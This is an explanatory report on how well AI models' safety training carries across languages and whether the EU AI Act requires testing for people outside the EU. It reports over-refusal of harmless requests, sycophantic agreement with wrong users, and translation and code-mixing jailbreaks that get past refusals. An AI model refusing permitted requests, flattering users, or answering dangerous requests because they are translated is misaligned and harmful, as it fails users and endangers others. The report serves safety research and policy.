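# AI model safety for people outside the regulator's jurisdiction

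## How can a model be regulated in one place and used in another?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, defines the term in much the same way. Most people have encountered these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few companies develop the most advanced models and offer them to most of the world. A few governments write the laws on how those companies must test and safeguard their models, and each government writes mainly for the people in its own territory.

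The best-known of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. It places most of its duties for AI models on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on a market. An unrepresented market is a country or language community that uses a model but has no say in the rules that bind its provider. Whether anyone must make the model safe for people there, and test its safety, depends partly on the law and partly on how the models work.

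### One set of weights, many countries

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text. After that they normally stay fixed until the next version, and the provider loads copies of the same file onto servers in its data centres. Questions from Nairobi and Berlin may go to different data centres, but they can be processed with identical weights. The file has no separate parts for Kenya and Germany. All the languages share the weights, so a model can learn a fact from English text and state it in Swahili.

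A provider can change what surrounds a model's weights from country to country. It can add a filter, usually a smaller program that reads questions or draft answers and blocks some of them. It can also put standing instructions ahead of every conversation, set an age limit, switch off a feature, hire support staff who read complaints in Portuguese, or decline to offer the service at all. For example, Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT advertisements remain limited to the US* that the ads appeared only in the US, and only to adults on free plans.

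OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a single global model that the company adapts to each place, including a pilot for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum. Some rules apply everywhere, such as a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction. Localization may change language or tone but not the substance of the facts. Where a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the reply should tell the user what type of information is missing and why. This policy still leaves room for considerable local adaptation. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes a reported plan for a version suited to the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates.

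A safety change to the shared weights reaches every user of that version, including users whose governments never asked for it. However, a provider that adds a filter because of a German law can limit it to Germany.

A provider can train a separate copy of the weights further for one country, at extra cost. Some companies also publish their weights, and people who download them don't get the provider's filters or support staff. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, notes that misuse of such open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

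### Training a model to refuse, and testing it

After its first round of training, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. It has learned to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous amount of writing, some of which is about poisons. The provider trains it to refuse afterwards.

1. Staff write down what the model should decline, what it should answer, and what it should answer with care.
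2. People, or other models, produce example conversations in which a harmful request meets a refusal. Further training on these examples shifts the weights towards such replies.
3. The model gives several answers to the same request. A person, or a second model that imitates people's judgements, scores them, and an algorithm moves the weights towards the answers with higher scores.
4. The provider adds filters to catch some of what still gets through.

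Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but it does not install a rule as a programmer would. If most of the examples were in English, refusal in Burmese depends on cross-lingual transfer, the degree to which behaviour trained in one language also appears in another. Transfer is partial, and failure rates differ between languages.

Providers look for failures mainly through model evaluations and red teaming. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. A tester might send it 500 harmful requests and count the refusals, then send 500 harmless requests that sound alarming. Refusing the harmless ones is called over-refusal, and it makes the model less useful. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully by rephrasing a request, inventing a fictional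 setting, splitting a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces, or translating it. An evaluation produces a number that a provider can compare from one version to the next. Red teaming is better at finding failures that nobody anticipated, but a provider can infer little from a handful of successful attacks about how often ordinary users will hit the same problem.

Either method covers only the languages that testers choose. Testers need requests in the language and a person or program able to judge the answers, and both are scarce for most languages. A low-resource language has little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) sorted languages into three groups by how much text is available online and how well models handle them. English, Spanish and Mandarin are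 in the high group; Hindi, Bengali and Arabic are in the middle group; and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, including Chichewa and Guarani, are in the low group. Other researchers draw the lines differently, so a study's "low-resource" results may cover languages that others would put in the middle group.

A language can have many speakers but little text. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages of poorer countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Classifying whole countries hides further gaps. Misra and colleagues classed each country by its dominant national language, so Angola, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo all count as high-resource, and the classification does not account for a Congolese user who writes in Lingala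 rather than French.

### Where the users are and where the rules are

ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced at a summit in Delhi that India had more than 100 million weekly users in February 2026. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026) reported that this made India the second-largest market after the United States.

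The broadest estimates for AI products in general come from Microsoft. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, based on data its own software sends back, adjusted for device markets and internet access. The figures below up to early 2026 are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures are from the Chinese technology site IT之家's news report on the next edition, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

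| Period | Global North | Global South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

The Global South is a loose political label for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. In the latest quarter, 16.2% of working-age people there used AI, compared with 28.8% in the North and 18.8% worldwide. The South still has more users because far more people live there. If *n* is the North's share of the world's working-age population, then 28.8*n* + 16.2(1 − *n*) = 18.8, which gives *n* ≈ 0.21. The South therefore has about 0.79 × 16.2 ÷ 18.8 of all users, or roughly two-thirds.

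That fraction needs correcting before it can be read as the share of users whom no rule protects. If the North has only a fifth of the world's working-age people, the South must include China, which has its own models and its own binding rules for them. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) note in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI has less of a presence there.

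ChatGPT's traffic gives a better idea of who depends on an American provider. Middle-income countries sent more than 40% of it in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) estimates that less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries and that 2.2 billion people worldwide are still offline. Mahler and colleagues estimate that high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user as low-income countries in May 2025, but only three times as many as upper-middle-income countries. For now, then, the typical user in an unrepresented market is more likely to live in a middle-income country than a low-income one.

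By comparison, few places have binding rules. IISD's summary describes "a small number of regulatory regimes" in which practices for managing AI risk are starting to become legal requirements. The European Union (about 450 million people), California (about 39 million) and a few other American states have rules that apply to developers of advanced models, as do China and South Korea in different forms. Most of Africa, Latin America and South Asia has no such rules, and the advice those regions receive will not change that soon. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that developing countries begin with voluntary industry standards and use existing laws where markets fail to protect people. It also observes that a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models. A government that follows the advice will rely, at least at first, on what those companies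 and their home regulators decide.

Where people live does not determine which language they write in. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations between 54,841 regular users and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Asia and Africa, people wrote in English more than the estimated number of English speakers would predict, and African languages were almost absent. Languages in which models scored below about 65 on a multilingual knowledge test were used less than 1% as much as English. Models averaged 41 in the five African languages with scores. This pattern is consistent with people using English because models were weak in other languages, but the study is descriptive and cannot prove that.

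It is also two years old, and usage has changed since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained share fastest since 2023. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in local languages. Better performance improves access, but it also leads people to use languages in which models have had less safety training. When models were poor at Burmese, many Burmese speakers had reason to use English, the language in which providers train and test most.

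### Three kinds of harm

Discussions of "safety abroad" tend to run together three problems that give a regulator very different reasons to act.

**A user gets a dangerous or wrong answer in their own language.** A mother in Malawi might ask in Chichewa how much paracetamol to give a feverish baby. The model could confuse two units and name a dose several times too high, when it would have given the right dose and a warning in English. Daepp and Slaughter warn of this type of inequality, in which gaps in who is harmed grow as gaps in access close. They also found that schoolwork was the main use for most users in two-thirds of countries, and more so in poorer ones, so many people who rely on these answers may be unable to check them easily.

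The family and the local clinic bear the harm. Malawi's government has every reason to prevent it but very little power over the provider. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has that power but almost no self-interested reason to use it, except to protect the Chichewa speakers who live in its territory.

**An attacker gets dangerous help by asking in a language where the model's safeguards are weak.** Suppose someone in Lyon asks in English how to make a pathogen more contagious, and the model refuses. They then use a free translation tool to submit the request in Zulu, get an answer and translate it back. No Zulu speaker is involved, and the victims may well be in France.

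A regulator has a strong selfish reason to test models in languages its own people don't speak, because someone planning to attack them can prompt a model in any language. Self-interest therefore justifies testing whether a model will help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks when asked in Zulu, but not whether its Zulu advice on infant fever is any good, since bad advice wouldn't endanger the regulator's own people.

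**Harm that begins in one country can spread to others.** In June 2017, the NotPetya malware entered companies through a Ukrainian accounting program and soon crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, among many others. That attack didn't involve a chatbot, but code that a model helped someone write to attack a bank in Dhaka could also spread across borders, and so could a disease.

A foreign regulator's interest in this case depends on how likely the damage is to spread to its own jurisdiction. That interest is high for malware that copies itself and low for a forged recording that inflames a district election. Even when the interest is high, a regulator that counts only the later victims at home will spend less on prevention than the total damage would warrant.

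The same weakness in a model can lead to all three. If its refusals fail in Zulu, they fail both for the attacker in Lyon and for a teenager in Durban who asks about ways to hurt herself. A provider that fixes the weakness in the model's weights, across all subjects, addresses both cases, whatever the regulator's motive. But training the model to refuse only questions about pathogens, or adding a filter only to the European service, does not protect the teenager.

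## Does testing a model in one language show that it is safe in others?

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Fewer than 1% of the requests got past its safeguards in English, compared with up to 79% in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues reported soon afterwards that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user wasn't trying to attack them. Recent papers, including *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) and a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), still rely on both results, although the figures are out of date for several leading models.

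### The gap has narrowed for some models

Deng and colleagues' test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 13 newer models. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, which is far less than a threefold difference. Lee and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant, although with 81,900 responses a gap of that size would normally be hard to put down to chance.

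The average combines models with very different results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer in the low-resource languages by less than half a percentage point. Gemini 3 Pro was less safe in them by 2.8 points, Mistral Large 3 by 8.8 points, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B by 17.4 points.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent the same requests in ten languages to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They tested 16 models at different randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every request ten times, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the answers. In 22 configurations, including every version of Grok, the failure rate was highest in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand Bengali is unlikely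 to explain the gap, because an audit of Grok's responses found incomprehension in only 2.2%. GPT models often followed the older pattern and failed most in Swahili or Javanese. Testing only in English would therefore have overestimated the danger in other languages for Grok and often underestimated it for GPT.

Test results in some languages help predict results in others. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from nine of the languages and used it to predict results in the tenth. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the statistical model rated the unsafe one as riskier about 87% of the time. These predictions are useful for guessing which requests will cause trouble, but they required data from nine languages and don't replace measuring the failure rate in the tenth.

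The good results also call for caution. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese can't represent thousands of other languages. MultiJail has been public for years, so providers may have trained their models on it. Providers have also since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The translations contain mistakes, such as "warm a car" for "hot-wire a car". Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali requests they checked.

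Even a correct translation can make an attack less effective. Lee and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, wrote or adapted 1,235 requests about weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive information. Most of the 14 models they tested gave less harmful help in Korean than in English, by an average of 10 points on a 100-point risk scale. However, red-teamers had refined those attacks in English against mostly American models. When the researchers cut each attack down to a plain request of one or two sentences, the five open models complied more often in Korean, by 6 points on average. The closed models, whose weights are not public, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points. Much of the open models' apparent safety in Korean therefore came from attacks that were less effective once translated.

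### Smaller models and less-tested languages

Many open models do much worse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a 2026 paper on the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. For *LSR* (2026), Faruna wrote harmful requests directly in the West African languages Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, phrased as a native speaker might phrase them. The refusal rate fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in these languages.

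*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts about caste, religion, politics, health and other subjects into each language. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and 18.7% were labelled unsafe. On a 5% sample, its labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

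The paper's best-known figure is a cross-language agreement of 12.8%. A prompt counts as consistent only if a model's answers to *all* its translations get the same label. Suppose each of 12 translations has an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, independently of the others. All 12 will get that label only 0.85¹² ≈ 14% of the time. A refusal in Tamil and a harmless explanation in Hindi also count as disagreement, although both are safe, and any labelling error by GPT-4o can make a consistent prompt count as inconsistent. On Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's less strict measure, consistency ranged from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3. The 12.8% therefore does not mean that 87% of safe answers become dangerous in translation.

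The rate of unsafe answers varied widely by model, from 1% for Grok-3 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and nearly 50% for the older, smaller Qwen 1.5. None of the ten models tested is a current flagship. Among the languages, Hindi and Marathi had the most safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and muddled replies. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar order with three other models, with safety dropping least in Hindi and Marathi and more sharply in Kannada and Gujarati. A provider that tests Hindi and reports that its model is safe in "Indian languages" would hide that difference.

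Lemofouet and colleagues searched for all published research on safety training in low-resource languages and narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50. They conclude that the gap persists, and that African languages have fewer safety tests than languages from other regions. Their review is a good guide to what researchers have studied. It is weaker evidence on whether the best models have closed the gap, because it does not pool the results into one estimate and cites neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues.

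### Agreeing with the user

A model can also do harm by going along with a user who is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models, across 38 languages and 33 topics ranging from technology to illegal activities.

Models often write broken sentences in languages they barely know, which makes their answers hard to score. Shah and colleagues avoided this by supplying two ready-made replies to each prompt. One agreed with the user, and the other disagreed or declined. They then calculated which reply the model considered more likely. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A reply with *N* tokens gets the score

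(1/*N*) × [log *P*(token 1) + log *P*(token 2) + … + log *P*(token *N*)],

where each *P* is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by *N* stops short replies from winning just because they are short. If the agreeing reply scores higher, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. The table shows how often this happened in 1.1 million comparisons. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

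| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

A model that understood nothing and picked at random would score 50%. Several figures in the last column are close to that, so they may reflect confusion more than a tendency to flatter. But on the most dangerous topics, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which confusion alone doesn't explain. Dangerous topics also got no extra protection. Mistral's gap between the first and last columns was 28.8 points for topics such as drug use and 29.0 points for neutral ones.

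These models are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. Shah and colleagues chose them partly because the method needs probabilities that are unavailable for closed models. They also argue that small models matter to people with poor internet connections, who may run one on their own device.

### Why safety training carries over, and why it fails

A model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. Sentences that mean the same thing in different languages often produce similar activations, so both knowledge and refusal can carry over from one language to another. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a single direction in the activations can often capture refusal. Roughly, the further a request pushes the activations in that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence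 that languages with safety training share this structure. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others too, as one would expect if refusals shared a common mechanism.

According to this explanation, English refusal training fails in another language when the request doesn't produce a strong enough signal of harm inside the model. The work on Qwen, Gemma and Llama supports this. Researchers could still detect from the activations that a request in a low-resource language was harmful, even when the model answered it, but the signal was weaker. Most of the research in Lemofouet and colleagues' review instead attributes the problem to first-round training that leaves the model with a poor grasp of the language. A model that barely knows the language needs far more text in it, but if the signal exists and is weak, strengthening it may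 take only a small change to the model. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a method that adjusts about 3% of a model's parameters and improves safety in ten languages without harming its general abilities.

Few languages have large collections of harmful requests paired with good refusals. According to work by Shen and colleagues that the review covers, adding examples helps most in languages the model already handles well. The quality of the examples also matters. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples did as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

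Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers trained them with particular attention to certain non-English languages, had almost no sycophancy gap between high- and low-resource languages, but both did much worse in languages almost absent from their training. Building a model for a region does not guarantee that it will be safe in that region's languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes the refusal gap as most acute in such models, with the Indian model Sarvam-30B as its example. Upadhayay and Behzadan, also in the review, found that training a safe model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the new text is harmless. A local developer who downloads an open model and trains it on Igala would need to test its safety again.

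A model's tokeniser splits text into tokens, which come mostly from languages with plenty of text. A common English word may be one token, while a Khmer word may be split into many. Shah and colleagues found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages with more tokens per word. They suggest that models refuse less reliably when a dangerous word is split into many tokens.

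This evidence is a correlation, although they call it causal, and languages that break into more fragments usually have less training data too. Their measure also counts the text between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese writers don't normally put spaces between words, so the measure exaggerates fragmentation in some of the worst-performing languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ruled out a cruder problem for South Asian scripts, because two multilingual tokenisers could represent all the text in the 12 languages they tested.

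Many people switch between Hindi and English, or Arabic and English, within a sentence. Banerjee and colleagues report that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English, about 69% in mixed language, and above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. With mixed language, the models' attention shifted from words such as "violence" to the harmless fragments around them. A correction that redirected attention to the important words recovered about 80% of the lost safety. Separate tests in Hindi and in English would miss this failure.

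After release, developers may edit a model's weights to correct a particular fact. Banerjee and colleagues describe tests of such edits in eight languages, in which corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A provider that fixes a wrong drug dose and checks the fix only in English could leave the old dose in place for Tamil speakers. Filters have a related weakness. Some developers now claim that their filters cover 17 or even 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that the training data relies heavily on machine translations of English examples.

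### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests. Over-refusal also varies by language, so it can make a model look safer in some languages than it is.

Lee and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. Some models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless requests in Korean as in English, so part of the apparent safety in Korean was general caution. Caution doesn't explain all of it, because when models did answer harmful requests, 12 of the 14 models gave less dangerous help in Korean. The Korean model Solar Open refused about 19% of harmless requests, more than any other model in the test, so local development doesn't prevent excessive refusals.

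The worst case in IndicSafe was Mistral 7B, which refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. The same model gave unsafe answers to 45.5% of all prompts across the 12 languages. It could refuse a Punjabi speaker's ordinary question and still give a harmful answer to a dangerous one. Changing the model's overall level of caution would reduce one problem but worsen the other, so the model has to get better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

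### A fluent answer can be wrong for the place

Suppose the model gives the mother in Malawi the right dose of paracetamol, in perfect Chichewa, and suggests watching her baby's fever at home for a few days. That may be reasonable advice in Britain, where most childhood fevers come from viruses that clear up by themselves. In Malawi it could delay a malaria test, but a British safety test translated into Chichewa would probably mark the answer as safe.

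Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b described toxic local products as safe for people. Someone translating English prompts would be unlikely to ask about those products. In tests covering 11 cultures, Banerjee and colleagues also found that small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still gave answers that local people judged insensitive or harmful.

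Lee and colleagues tested the effects of language and context separately by writing versions of the same request in English and Korean, set in either the United States or South Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer about obtaining an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused, citing local law, when the city was Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused a question about smuggling from Mexico to the United States but planned a route from China to Korea. These are hand-picked cases. On average, moving the setting to Korea made answers safer by about 4 points, while changing the language had a 10-point effect. Korea is a rich country with its own AI industry, so the same may not hold for Malawi.

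*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test that takes its context from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines across 13 countries. The researchers used AI models to extract specific rules in the original languages and then to turn those rules into 51,000 examples of permitted and forbidden text. Five models labelled each example, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time.

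BabelSafe tests the filters around chatbots rather than the chatbots themselves. Qwen3Guard's largest version caught 44% of plain requests that broke a rule, but 4% when the same intentions were phrased as professional or official inquiries suited to the region. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% and 72%, but Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule along with each request. Their own filter, trained on BabelSafe data and also given the rules, caught 99% and 97%, but it wrongly flagged 19% of the permitted inquiries.

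Qwen3Guard did far better on older multilingual tests, so poor language skills can't be the main reason for its low scores. Some of the rules cover things a general filter was never meant to detect, such as hiding a required label on AI-generated content. Still, the results show that a filter can handle a country's language and still miss violations of its rules. But a test built from AI regulation requires an existing regulation, which limits its use in many unrepresented markets. BabelSafe includes no South Asian or sub-Saharan African language, and its German, Italian, Dutch and Spanish sections are all based on the EU AI Act.

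Wrong local advice does more damage when nobody is there to correct it. In *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) describe how a team at the University of California, Berkeley interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious work, while people in richer countries were generally more cautious. Where institutions were overstretched, models had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists.

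A chatbot explains the law to people in Singapore's small claims tribunals, where they appear without lawyers. It saves them legal fees, but they have no lawyer to notice its mistakes. In Mexico, one teacher had students check ChatGPT's answers to maths and physics questions, which is good practice in spotting errors. Other Mexican teachers had received no guidance, and some schools had only one computer. Interviewees in South America, Africa and Asia were mostly positive about the technology, and an imperfect chatbot may well be an improvement for someone who could never afford a lawyer.

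Interviews with 56 people show why equal failure rates need not mean equal harm. A wrong answer about a filing deadline does little harm if a lawyer reads it first, but someone who relies on it alone can lose their case. No company the team spoke to said it had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, and several of the examples come from wealthy places such as Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

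### Each language needs its own sample

Even a provider that tests many languages can hide a bad result by averaging. Suppose a model fails on 1% of harmful requests in nine languages and on 20% in a tenth. The average is

(9 × 1% + 20%) ÷ 10 = 2.9%.

Someone who saw only the 2.9% average would not know that one group of users faced a failure rate 20 times as high as everyone else's. Weighting the average by use makes this worse when few people use the language, because its failures then have less effect on the total. If the tenth language accounts for 1% of requests, the overall rate falls to 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 1.2%.

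Small samples can hide failures too. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 independent harmful requests in Hausa and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

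If a model gives no harmful answers in a test, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a rough upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. For a test of 300 harmful requests in Hausa, that limit would be 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through the test without giving a harmful answer. If Hausa speakers then sent it 100,000 harmful requests a month, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

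If the tester instead spreads the 300 requests over ten languages, with 30 in each, and again sees no failures, the true rate for any one language could be as high as 9.5%. Pooling the results gives the 1% figure again, but only for the mixture of languages in the test. That figure would justify a claim about Hausa only if the tester already knew that the model failed equally often in all ten languages, and results such as Grok's and Mistral's give no reason to assume that.

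The requests must also be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests provide less information than 300 different requests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Running each request several times still helps, since Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more between runs in low-resource languages, but the repeats don't count as new requests. MultiJail's 315 requests per language are just enough to support a 1% limit if the model refuses every one and the translations are sound. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker will look for other kinds, and a mother with a sick child may ask about something no tester included.

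## Does the EU AI Act require tests for people outside the EU?

The EU AI Act does not require providers to test their models in any particular language. It requires providers of the most advanced models to test for certain large-scale dangers to the EU, and some of those tests would be inadequate if done only in English. People outside the EU also benefit from this testing, though mostly incidentally.

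The EU AI Act binds companies anywhere in the world if they offer their models in the EU, but this doesn't settle whether they have to assess risks to people outside the EU.

### Which companies the Act binds

Under the current wording of Article 2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* reproduces, the Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers based elsewhere. It covers OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou as well as Mistral in Paris. An overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the scope in the same way.

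The AI Act's rules on models apply when a company places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as making a model available in the EU for the first time. A company that offered a model only in India and Kenya would have no duties under these rules.

The Act also covers foreign companies that provide or use AI systems abroad if someone uses the output in the EU. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants, and may contain a general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 22* gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor to do work with AI. Without this rule, the European company could avoid the Act by moving the software offshore. The rule protects people in Europe. Article 2 also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", but not affected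 persons elsewhere.

The Act doesn't require safety tests for most of the models it covers. Article 53 requires ordinary providers to document how they tested a model but doesn't prescribe any tests (Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Articles 51, 53 and 55). Article 55 requires evaluations only for models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

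Many of the models with the widest safety gaps between languages fall far below that line. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³.

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Article 55 does not require the provider of such a model to test it in any language unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

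### Whose harm counts

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess and reduce "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The definition of systemic risk therefore determines what they must test for.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models. The amendments of July 2026, which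 the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, did not change this definition.

The wording can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, both causes explain the impact on the Union market, so a harm counts only if it affects that market. On the broad reading, a model that many Europeans use already has the required impact on the market, and harm to public health or society counts wherever it happens.

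Suppose a political party uses an advanced model to send millions of Kenyans personalised falsehoods in Swahili in the week before an election. On the broad reading, the provider has to consider this risk in advance, but on the narrow reading, only if the damage would also reach Europe.

Several passages support the broad reading. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, lists major accidents, harm to democratic processes and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or community, without requiring the city or community to be in Europe. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as disinformation at scale and easier development of biological weapons, also without a territorial limit. The drafters could have counted only harm within the EU, as they did in Article 3, which defines a "widespread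 infringement" partly by the number of member states in which people suffer harm.

The Act's criteria for a model's reach give the broad reading less support than they first appear to. The Commission can use the list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* to classify a model below the computation threshold as a systemic-risk model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users "established in the Union". The next criterion, the number of registered end-users, has no territorial limit, and neither does the reference to end-users in the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Kenyan users could therefore help to bring a model under the strictest rules. But these criteria determine which models the rules cover, while Article 3(65) determines which risks the provider must then assess.

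The narrow reading fits the definition better. Both causes begin with "due to" and most naturally explain the impact on the Union market. On the broad reading, any popular model would meet the market condition, so the condition would exclude hardly any risks. The broad reading also makes the phrase "at Union level" in Article 55 hard to explain.

Under Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act's aim is to protect against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its own internal market, and it would be surprising if a law of that kind contained an unstated duty to protect Kenyan elections. A lawyer could still argue that "in the Union" describes only the systems, so that their effects elsewhere also count. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

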